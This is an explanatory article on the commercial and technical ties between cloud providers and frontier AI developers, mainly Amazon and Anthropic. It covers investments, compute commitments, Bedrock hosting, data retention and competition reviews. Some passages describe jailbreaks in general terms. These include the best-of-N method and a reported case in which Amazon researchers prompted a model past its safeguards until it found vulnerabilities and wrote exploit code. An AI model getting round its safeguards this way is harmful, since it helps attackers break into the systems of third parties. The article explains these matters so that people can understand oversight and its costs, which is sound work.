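# Cloud providers as partners and gatekeepers of frontier AI, and the security role of their research teams

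## Cloud providers, frontier AI developers and hosted models

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Training takes more computing power than most companies could own, so Anthropic and OpenAI rent it from cloud providers, companies that hire out the machines in their data centres. The largest are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. All three also sell access to other companies' models. A model that customers use through a provider's service is called a hosted model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have invested billions of dollars in the developers whose models they host, and they also build their own. Amazon's researchers have also tested a partner's model for weaknesses, with large consequences.

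Much of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition and consumer-protection agency, used its legal power to demand documents from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic, which gave them access to private contracts and internal memos. The documents run only to September 2024, and the published version redacts many names and figures, so readers often learn that "at least one" partnership contains a term but not which partnership it is.

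### What the computing is for

A model consists mostly of its weights, billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it produces. In training, the developer runs text, images and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output. Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 model, on more than 15 trillion tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), which FTC staff estimate is equivalent to roughly 112 million novels. In a further round of training, called fine-tuning, the developer often has people rank the model's answers and uses the rankings to adjust how it behaves.

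After training a model, the developer has to serve it. Each user prompt requires a new calculation with the finished weights, called inference. Unlike training, serving continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and it requires more chips as the number of users grows. When Anthropic announced a larger supply of computing from Amazon in April 2026, it said the capacity was for both training and inference. It also admitted that a surge in consumer use had made Claude, its family of models, less reliable at peak hours.

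Both jobs run on specialised chips that carry out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Nvidia sells such chips to anyone who can get them, but the FTC staff found that customers could only rent Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPU and Microsoft's Maia, each from the company that designed it. Software written for one kind of chip may not run on another, so a developer that builds around Trainium may have to rewrite its software to move to a cheaper cloud provider.

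The chips also need buildings, fast networks between machines, cooling and a lot of electricity. In the second quarter of 2024, Microsoft reported capital spending of $19 billion and Alphabet, Google's parent, $13 billion, most of it on this kind of infrastructure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. One cloud provider told the FTC that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources" available. At least one of the companies in the study believed that only a few companies could build models more advanced than those of the time. If they were right, a developer without a very large supplier could not compete at the frontier, however good its researchers were.

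Frontier AI developers have few infrastructure suppliers, but new ones can still enter the market. OpenAI also has an infrastructure deal with Oracle, and Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### What makes a provider "primary"

A developer's primary cloud provider is the one it names as its main source of computing, though "primary" is less exact than it sounds. FTC staff found that one partnership entitles the cloud company to be described this way. They discuss the description as branding, alongside another provider's remark that the association with its partner had attracted customers.

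Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider from 2019, and the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI ends Microsoft exclusivity; frees path for Amazon, Google deals*, Microsoft keeps the title of "primary cloud partner" and, with it, the right to offer OpenAI's products first on Azure, unless Microsoft decides not to support them. OpenAI may now also sell through Microsoft's rivals.

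Anthropic describes its arrangement more vaguely. It calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", a phrase that Amazon repeats, but doesn't say which workloads it counts as critical. AWS is not its only supplier and may not be the one it pays most. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing, as described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, discloses commitments to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by some point in 2029. Because the Amazon figure is only a minimum and the SpaceXAI figure is a maximum, Anthropic could still end up spending more with Amazon in total, but its monthly payments to SpaceXAI look much larger for the next few years.

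### Two routes to the same model

A customer can get access to a model directly from its developer. Anthropic offers access through the Claude.ai website, the Claude Code programming tool and the Claude Platform, where a company's software sends requests to the model over an application programming interface (API). The customer has an account with Anthropic and pays it directly.

The other way to use a model is through a cloud provider. Amazon's service is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google offers models on Google Cloud through what it has called Vertex AI. The FTC calls these services "Model-as-a-Service". A business logs in to its existing cloud account, picks a model from a catalogue and sends prompts to the provider's service, which returns the answers and adds the charge to the cloud bill. DoorDash, the delivery company, built a voice assistant on Bedrock. According to Anthropic,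 more than 100,000 customers ran Claude on Bedrock in April 2026.

The appeal for a business is mostly administrative. OpenAI's models arrived on Google Cloud in October 2026, at first as a preview for selected customers. 量子位's *死对头牵手！GPT住进Gemini家，OpenAI半年集齐三大云*, a Chinese-language account of the launch, said customers would get a single bill, their existing security and access controls, and a gateway that keeps prompts and outputs inside a set boundary. A bank or a hospital may care more about these than about a few points on a benchmark. The launch put OpenAI's models on all three of the big US clouds (Slashdot, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*, 2026), where Claude was already available.

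The routes overlap. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on Amazon's chips, so a customer who deals only with Anthropic may still be using a machine in an Amazon data centre. In April 2026 Anthropic also announced a Claude Platform on AWS, which lets customers use Anthropic's own full service through their AWS account and pay for it on their AWS bill.

The choice of access channel still has practical effects. Anthropic warns in its listing documents that customer identity checks vary between channels, which could make it harder to keep malicious users out, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A model can also return on one channel before another. After the June 2026 shutdown, described below, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave July 1 as the date for its own services but no date for the three clouds, promising only to restore access there "as quickly as possible".

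### Weights, safeguards and jailbreaks

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model. Some developers release "open-weights" models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed, so customers can send them prompts and read the answers but never get the weights.

Closed models also let a developer put safeguards between the user and the model to keep it from helping with harmful tasks. Some safeguards train the model to decline these tasks. Others operate outside the model, such as limits on access and monitoring for patterns of misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small group of trusted partners doing defensive security work. Anthropic says Fable 5 has no unique offensive abilities because of its safeguards,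 a claim that depends heavily on how well they work.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests to a model and the model's answers as they pass, and blocks those it classifies as potentially harmful. Classifiers miss some harmful content and block some that is harmless. Anthropic therefore sets its own to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a margin of safety, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

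Much security work is dual-use, meaning that defenders and attackers ask for the same thing. A programmer at an online shop might paste the login page's code into a model and ask whether anyone could get in without a password, so that the shop can fix the page. An attacker with a copy of the code could ask the same question in order to break in. The classifier can't identify the user. Anthropic puts the search for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in an ambiguous middle category, while it treats a request to build a chain of exploits (working attacks on such flaws) as plainly harmful. Its classifiers for Fable 5 block both, so they also block some legitimate work. When Anthropic tightened them after June, it said that they would stop more harmless coding and debugging requests, and CyberScoop expected defensive work with the model to get even harder.

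A jailbreak, sometimes called a bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak might get one kind of answer that the classifier blocks only as a precaution, while a universal jailbreak opens up a wide range of harmful uses. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. It also wrote that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the practical aim is for friendly testers to find the serious ones first.

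Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. A red-teamer may type exactly the same prompts as a criminal, but has permission and uses the results differently.

### Six roles for one company

A cloud provider can have six kinds of relationship with a developer, and Amazon has all six with Anthropic. The least comfortable is probably competition. Amazon sells its own model, Nova 2. In The Next Web's *Amazon admits its AI models lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic*, Peter DeSantis, who is in charge of Amazon's AI models and chips, concedes that the company's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work. He hopes to close the gap within about a year.

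| Role | What the provider does | Amazon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Rents out chips for training and serving | Over one million Trainium2 chips run Claude (Anthropic) |
| Investor | Holds a stake and gains if the developer's value rises | Non-voting shares, according to press reports that the FTC cites |
| Reseller | Sells access to the developer's models | Claude on Bedrock |
| Customer | Builds the models into its own products | Claude in Amazon Connect, Kiro and Amazon Quick (Amazon) |
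| Competitor | Offers models of its own to the same buyers | Nova 2 (The Next Web) |
| Security tester | Looks for ways past a model's safeguards | The report on Fable 5 in June 2026 |

Other providers combine several of these roles. Google supplies Anthropic with computing, invests in it and sells its models next to Google's own Gemini.

The roles conflict. As an investor and reseller, Amazon earns money when customers choose Claude, but it would rather they chose its own model, Nova. FTC staff also found providers with access to information an ordinary rival wouldn't have, including developers' confidential finances and details of how they build their models. One provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. Anthropic's filing, as summarised by NDTV Profit, lists the risk that the big clouds will favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to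 computing.

None of this shows that any provider has acted in bad faith, and a security team may do honest work inside a company with mixed interests. But those interests affect how outsiders read the team's findings, and in June 2026 the role of security tester conflicted with all the other roles.

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, three days after the model's release, the White House sent Anthropic a letter that put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls (legal limits on passing a technology to foreigners), according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The Next Web wrote that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly triggered this step. Anthropic could not reliably check its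 users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

The case raises three questions. When one company supplies, partly owns and competes with another, who depends on whom? Who may test a hosted model, and with whose permission? When a tester gets past the safeguards, who should be told first, and what should they do?

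## What developers and cloud providers exchange: money, chips and customers

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its deal with Amazon became one of the best documented of the large AI partnerships. In outline, Amazon invests in Anthropic in return for shares or the right to shares later. Anthropic promises to buy computing from Amazon for years ahead, much of it on chips that Amazon designed. Amazon also sells its cloud customers access to Claude, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Google has a similar arrangement with Anthropic, and Microsoft and Amazon each have one with OpenAI.

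### What Amazon has invested

Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and by the end of 2025 it had invested $8 billion. It added $5 billion in April 2026, bringing the total to $13 billion, a figure found in many press accounts but now out of date. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon's second-quarter report shows another $5 billion, for a total of $18 billion by June 30, with $15 billion still available to Anthropic.

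The first $8 billion was in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, so they gain value when the borrower does. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's notes and shares together were worth about $74 billion on paper in its April filing, when investors had last valued all of Anthropic at $380 billion. Under accounting rules, Anthropic records any increase in the notes' value as a loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of 2026 to notes and similar instruments, so most of the loss was not money Anthropic had spent.

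Amazon also got a good price. Its April investment valued Anthropic at $350 billion, although other investors had bought in at a higher valuation in February and some had since offered to invest at over $800 billion. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) took this as a sign that Amazon had negotiated better terms than other investors. Anthropic was very short of computing power that spring, which may have strengthened Amazon's bargaining position.

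Amazon says only that the remaining money depends on "certain commercial milestones". Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, which draws on Anthropic's filing, reports that Amazon releases the money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out those levels in the contracts it published (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so outsiders can't judge how hard they are to reach. The levels probably refer to capacity on AWS, in which case Anthropic gets more of the money by taking more computing capacity from Amazon.

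### Shares without votes

Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board and no observer (someone who attends board meetings without a vote), and its shares carry no voting rights, according to Mint's report on the filing Anthropic made in order to sell shares. Claims that Amazon has a seat contradict that filing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

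The size of Amazon's stake is less clear. Its agreement with Anthropic caps the stake at 12%, and Amazon could have waived the cap but chose not to. Yet Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gives Amazon 14.7% after the listing, and 23.8% if it exchanged all its notes for shares.

The two percentages may count the shares differently. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), but about $1.5 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. On the larger count, 14.7% becomes about 11%, which is under the cap.

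At $83 a share, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth nearly $160 billion, not counting the notes. Each $1 change in the share price changes that value by about $1.9 billion. Amazon has no vote on how Anthropic is run but would lose a great deal of money if Anthropic did badly.

### What Anthropic has to buy

In return, Anthropic committed in April 2026 to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. The agreement gives it up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity, measured by the electricity the data centres draw, and Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* compares 3.5 gigawatts to the power used by all the homes in Chicago. The commitment covers Amazon's Graviton processors and its Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, with an option to buy later generations.

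Under the more exact terms in the October filing, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and pay Amazon any shortfall. It can't cancel unless Amazon commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to keep its side of the contract. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic pays only as the capacity is delivered, which partly protects it by not requiring payment for machines Amazon hasn't installed.

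Spread evenly, $110 billion over ten years is $11 billion a year. How heavy that looks depends almost entirely on which revenue figure one sets it against:

| Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $11 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $4.6 billion | 240% |
| Annual rate at the time of the April 2026 deal | $30 billion | 37% |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | $67.8 billion | 16% |

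In April, Anthropic promised to pay Amazon more than twice as much per year as Anthropic had earned the previous year. By autumn, the same annual amount was about a sixth of Anthropic's revenue. Actual annual payments will probably start below $11 billion and rise as Amazon delivers more capacity.

Amazon is only one of Anthropic's suppliers. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay that amount for now, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then sold about 956 million shares in the listing (Anthropic, 2026), which at $83 each comes to $79.4 billion before fees.

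Anthropic's computing deals look harder to afford in later years. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that the five deals with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by 50% to match that.

Critics call such deals circular because the same companies put money into Anthropic and then get it back. This was almost literally true in 2023. Muppidi and Huang recount that Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion, and that Anthropic spent much of the money on their cloud services. Anthropic's revenue that year was $41 million. The description fits 2026 less well, because customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, more than its total computing bill of $8.95 billion for the same period.

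The newer contracts still rely heavily on supplier credit. According to Rijo, the chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept notes instead of cash for up to $42 billion of the rent Anthropic owes it, with 9% interest added to the debt. If demand for Claude fell short, Anthropic would owe its suppliers for past as well as future computing.

### What the providers earn from resale

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also bring Anthropic a large share of its customers. Sales through Amazon and Google came to about $2.16 billion in 2025, or 47% of Anthropic's revenue. Reuters calculated from the fees in Anthropic's IPO prospectus that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales (*Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026).

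The clouds' cut of sales may have risen since. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the three clouds accounted for 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which works out at $7.8 billion, and that its fees to all sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the clouds received all of that increase, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar of those sales. Their actual cut was probably lower, because the fee figure includes other partners.

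When a business sends Claude a prompt through Bedrock, Amazon may well earn money twice. It keeps a fee for the sale. Anthropic also uses some of the capacity it rents from Amazon to run Claude on Bedrock, so part of Anthropic's share can go back to Amazon as payment for the chips.

Anthropic accepts the fee because cloud providers give it access to their customers. It doesn't need a sales team in every bank that already has an AWS contract. In 2023, only 11% of its revenue came through cloud providers. The arrangement also lets three competitors see its pricing and commercial terms, which Anthropic lists as a risk in its prospectus.

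### How the other partnerships compare

| Partnership | Money from the provider | Purchases by the developer | Exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion invested by June 2026, up to $15 billion more | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | None |
| Google and Anthropic | Up to $40 billion committed | At least $121.3 billion | None |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Part of a $26 billion private share sale in November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion | None |
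| Microsoft and OpenAI | Stake of about 27% in October 2025 | $250 billion more of Azure services, agreed in October 2025 | Ended; new products still come to Azure first |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Up to $50 billion | $38 billion over seven years, later enlarged by $100 billion over eight | None over OpenAI's models in general |

Anthropic has committed to buy more from Google than from Amazon. Its minimum payment to Google was $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion in the November version. The October commitment ran only to 2033, so the yearly amount is also larger, at about $15 billion against $11 billion for Amazon. Anthropic still calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider, despite the smaller minimum payment.

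Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so that money depends on how well Claude sells, while Amazon's depends on how much computing Anthropic takes. Rijo found both the revenue targets and Amazon's capacity levels blacked out. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031, on top of the minimum, for more of Google's TPU chips from Google and other suppliers.

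Microsoft came to Anthropic late and has the smallest deal of the three. The two companies signed their cloud contract in November 2025, as Reuters notes, and Anthropic's minimum payment to Microsoft is less than half what it owes Amazon. Microsoft bought shares at the time of the listing, in a $26 billion private sale that also included Alphabet, Nvidia and Broadcom.

Exclusivity mattered most between Microsoft and OpenAI, where it restricted both where OpenAI could buy computing and where it could sell its models. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply computing in return for a right of first refusal, which let it offer new capacity before OpenAI asked anyone else. It gave up that right in October 2025, in a restructuring that left it with about 27% of OpenAI. The restriction on selling models lasted until the companies renegotiated in April 2026.

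Amazon has since made a deal with OpenAI similar to its deal with Anthropic. In November 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS. Early in 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, more than it has promised Anthropic (The News compared the two investments), and OpenAI increased its purchases. OpenAI's models became available on Bedrock the same year. Amazon now sells Claude, GPT and its own Nova models in one catalogue, and it owns or is buying a share in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

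This makes Amazon less dependent on Anthropic than it was in 2024, because a Bedrock customer who can't get Claude can now use another frontier model on the same bill. By October 2026, Anthropic could no longer advertise Claude as the only frontier model on all three big clouds, as it still could in April.

### What each side could do to the other

Amazon could put the most pressure on Anthropic by favouring other customers when new chips arrive. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as having "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more demand than it can serve. If Trainium deliveries were delayed by a few months, Anthropic would lose sales and perhaps its lead in training the next model. Amazon could also raise its resale fee when the terms allow, give Nova or GPT a better place in the catalogue, or withhold money by interpreting the milestones strictly.

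Any of this would hurt Amazon. It built a campus of data centres for Anthropic's use, Project Rainier, which had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips at launch. Amazon could rent those chips to someone else, but few customers need that many, and fewer have software that runs on Trainium. It would also put at risk its shareholding in Anthropic, which is worth more than $100 billion.

Amazon says that Anthropic's engineers talk almost daily with engineers at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, and that results from training Claude influence the design of later Trainium chips. Amazon is trying to sell an alternative to Nvidia's chips and would find that help difficult to replace.

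Anthropic's best option against Amazon is to expand elsewhere. It can sign its next contract with Google, Microsoft or SpaceXAI, and offer new models first through its own services. Leaving Amazon altogether would make little sense, because Anthropic would still owe the minimum payment. It would be paying up to $110 billion for machines it no longer used while renting others to do the same work.

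No one has publicly tested how quickly Anthropic could move its work if it had to, and the company doesn't disclose how much runs on each kind of chip. It runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and treats all its computing as a single pool. If a model already works on several kinds of chip, redirecting some requests could take days or less. A training run is harder to move because its software is tuned to one kind of chip.

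The larger obstacle is finding spare computing capacity. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. Even its April deal with Amazon, a longtime partner, was due to take about eight months to deliver nearly 1 gigawatt. If Anthropic suddenly lost Amazon's capacity, it would probably have to turn customers away for about a year, even if its software ran well elsewhere.

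Customers face a smaller version of the same problem. A business that loses access to Claude on Bedrock can buy it from Google Cloud or directly from Anthropic, but it has to set up a new account, repeat its security checks and connect its programs to a different service. This might take a small company an afternoon, but it could take a hospital months.

Using several clouds protects Anthropic from a quarrel with any one of them. It also gives Anthropic a credible alternative when it negotiates new capacity, and keeps part of the service running if one supplier fails. But the guaranteed payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to $276.2 billion, and Sean notes that Anthropic owes them whether or not it uses the capacity. All three companies also resell Claude, own shares in Anthropic and compete with it, so spreading work among them does little to protect Anthropic where their interests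 are the same.

SpaceXAI is a partial exception, since it doesn't run one of the big cloud catalogues, but its contract gives Anthropic less security. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by capefearadvisors, reports from SpaceX's prospectus that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore leave quickly if it finds something better, but it could also lose the capacity far faster than it could replace it.

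### What competition authorities found

In a study published in January 2025, FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They noted that the contracts required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. They said the partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing and skilled engineers, and more expensive for a developer to change cloud provider.

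The study gathered facts and didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. Anthropic's later filing supports the concern about changing provider quite strongly, because a minimum payment still owed after a move is a direct cost of moving. It is less clear that the partnerships tie a developer to one cloud, since Anthropic has added Microsoft as a supplier and OpenAI has expanded to Amazon and Google since the study.

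In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the same partnerships counted as mergers. British law can treat a minority investment as a merger if it gives the investor "material influence" over the other company's policy, which requires much less than outright control. The CMA closed all three cases without a full investigation:

- In September 2024 it found that the Amazon and Anthropic partnership fell outside its powers, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies' combined share of any UK market was too small.
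- In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.
- In March 2025 it found that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved from there to control, so no new merger had taken place.

The CMA decided only whether it had the power to investigate, not whether the partnerships harm competition, so these decisions favour the companies less than they might seem to. The reason for closing the Amazon case is also weaker now. Anthropic's worldwide revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If only 1% of the 2026 figure came from the UK, that would be about $330 million. A new investment by Amazon would be unlikely to escape review on grounds of size, although the CMA would still have to decide whether non-voting shares and a supply contract amount to material influence.

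In July 2025, a CMA inquiry into the cloud market itself concluded that competition in UK cloud services was not working well and recommended a closer investigation of AWS and Microsoft. The inquiry dealt with cloud customers generally, and the cost of switching was again one of their central complaints. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says in its filing that its ties to the big cloud providers have already drawn antitrust scrutiny and could draw more.

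## Who controls a model once it runs on a provider's cloud

Anthropic has to pay Amazon for computing for the next ten years, but when Claude runs on Bedrock, Anthropic's staff can't access the machines, which Amazon operates. Amazon also stores some of the conversations. On Microsoft's Foundry, by contrast, Anthropic runs the model and Microsoft handles billing. Customers may hardly notice the difference, since the answers look much the same, but it matters when somebody wants to read a conversation, block an account or shut the model off.

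### A request on Bedrock

Suppose a programmer at an insurance company uses Bedrock to ask Fable 5 to look for security flaws in the company's claims website. The request goes through roughly these steps, though AWS and Anthropic don't publish the exact order of the automated checks.

| Step | Who operates it | Who can read the request | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and permissions | AWS | Nobody needs to | AWS, or the insurer's own administrators |
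| AWS's abuse checks | AWS | Automated systems, and AWS staff in some cases | AWS |
| Anthropic's safety classifiers | Probably AWS, running Anthropic's software | Automated systems | Anthropic, through the way it sets the classifiers |
| The model | AWS | Nobody at Anthropic | The model, if its training leads it to decline |
| Storage for up to 30 days | AWS | AWS staff, if a classifier flags the content | The insurer, but it then loses access to Fable 5 |

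Amazon sets the access criteria for each Claude model on Bedrock. In November 2026, Fable 5 was open to every Bedrock customer and Mythos 5 required verification, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*. However, Fable 5 works only for customers who let AWS keep their prompts and answers for possible human review. AWS blocks requests from any account with a stricter privacy setting, under the rules in its *Data retention*.

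Anthropic also has some say over the heaviest users of a service it doesn't run. An account can send 2 million tokens a minute by default and can ask for up to 5 million, but a higher limit needs Anthropic's approval.

AWS runs its own abuse checks on Fable 5 "offline", on stored traffic, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. These checks can lead to an account's suspension, but they probably come too late to prevent an answer. One exception is apparent child sexual abuse material in images, which AWS may block immediately and report to the authorities.

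Anthropic's safety classifiers are the checks most likely to stop the programmer. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models it thinks need extra safeguards, states that the classifiers apply to all traffic, even from customers whose data nobody stores. On Bedrock, the classifiers presumably run inside AWS's systems as part of the software Anthropic delivered, because Anthropic's staff have no access to those systems. In that case, Anthropic would decide what to block and AWS would keep the classifiers running.

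The classifiers block searches for vulnerabilities, so the insurer's request could well fail at this point. When the model launched, AWS told customers that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer blocked requests at Opus prices. By November, Anthropic was telling programmers in its guide to build this fallback into their own software.

### Who holds the weights

When Anthropic delivers a model to Amazon, AWS copies the software into what it calls a Model Deployment Account. According to AWS's *Data protection*, in a version from just before Fable 5's release, AWS keeps one such account for each developer in every AWS region (a group of data centres that a customer can choose). The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts. Developers can't enter them, so they can't see Bedrock's logs or its customers' prompts and answers.

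This protects customers, as AWS says, but it also means that a competitor has a working copy of Anthropic's most valuable asset. AWS says that Bedrock uses "zero operator access", a design meant to keep operators away from customers' data, with exceptions for abuse checks. AWS doesn't say publicly which of its staff, if any, could copy a model's weights. Anthropic can't inspect the accounts itself, so it would probably have to rely on Amazon to notice a theft.

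However, bypassing a model's safeguards doesn't require access to its weights. Amazon's researchers did it with prompts in June 2026, though what permission they had is a separate question.

Google Cloud sells Claude in two versions, one managed by Google and one by Anthropic. In the Google-managed version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google operates the service, handles the data, and sets quotas and retirement dates. Those dates can differ from Anthropic's own, so a model might disappear from Google Cloud while Anthropic still sells it, or stay there after Anthropic retires it. The Anthropic-managed version is for customers who want Anthropic's own features billed through Google. It resembles the Claude Platform on AWS, for which AWS lists both itself and Anthropic as data processors, meaning companies that handle personal data on a customer's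 behalf. AWS lists only itself as a data processor for Bedrock.

Anthropic runs every Claude model on Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options. Some Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models can run on Azure's machines, where Microsoft confirms that Anthropic still runs the inference. Fable and Mythos run only on "Anthropic infrastructure". Anthropic rents much of that infrastructure, so a customer who buys Fable 5 through Microsoft may get answers from a machine owned by Amazon or Google.

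The arrangement for Claude is unusual even for Foundry. For many other developers' models, Microsoft manages the hosting, can screen prompts with its own content filter, and doesn't share the prompts with the developer. With Claude, Microsoft controls who can log in, but Anthropic handles the prompts. Microsoft also gives Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume, according to a copy of Microsoft's documentation from April 2026.

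| | Bedrock | Google Cloud (Google managed) | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs Fable 5 | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Who stores its 30-day data | AWS | Google | Anthropic |
| Whose staff may review flagged content | AWS's | Google's; accounts of Anthropic's access conflict | Anthropic's |
| Can Claude requests stay in the EU? | Yes, for at least some models | Yes, for at least some models | No |

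European customers care a lot about the last row. Bedrock and Google charge 10% extra to keep requests within a chosen area. Foundry offers only a worldwide option and, for models on Azure, a US one. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, didn't allow Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason.

### Why Anthropic required 30 days of data

Before Fable 5, a business could use Claude on Bedrock without anyone storing its conversations, an arrangement known as zero data retention. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it required every platform to keep all of the model's prompts and answers for 30 days. It has since applied the same rule to Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

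Anthropic's reason for retaining data is that some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. If each variation had a 1 in 200 chance, independently of the others, at least one of 500 attempts would succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). Each failure might look like an odd question from a customer, and the pattern across 500 of them would be hard to miss only if the requests had been retained.

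The same applies to an espionage campaign spread over many accounts or a criminal using a company's stolen login. Anthropic also used the data to study and fix jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic admitted that the policy had "real costs for us with customers".

At launch, customers on Bedrock had to agree to a setting called "provider_data_share". AWS warned that their data would then leave its "data and security boundary" and go to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported the complaints. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, called Bedrock "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features" because it had lost its neutral position between companies and model developers, which he argued had been its whole value.

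Some of the objections were legal. American health companies need a special contract with any firm that handles patient data, and many had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. Farris also worried that European data held by Anthropic would be subject to US legal demands. That objection is weaker because AWS is also an American company, so its European customers already faced this risk. Storing data at Anthropic would give US authorities a second company to ask for it.

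His complaints about the rollout are harder to answer. AWS gave security teams no advance notice, and it put the instructions for blocking the new setting in a subsection of its documentation. It also sent the setting's log entries to a different place from Bedrock's usual ones, so a company's alarms could miss an employee switching it on.

AWS later changed the arrangement. By September 8, when *AWS adds Claude Fable 5.1 to Bedrock & AWS platform* (Mitchell, 2026) described the terms for the next model, Amazon's own staff were doing the safety review. Under AWS's current rules, the stored data stays with AWS. The old setting still exists, but choosing it no longer sends anything to Anthropic.

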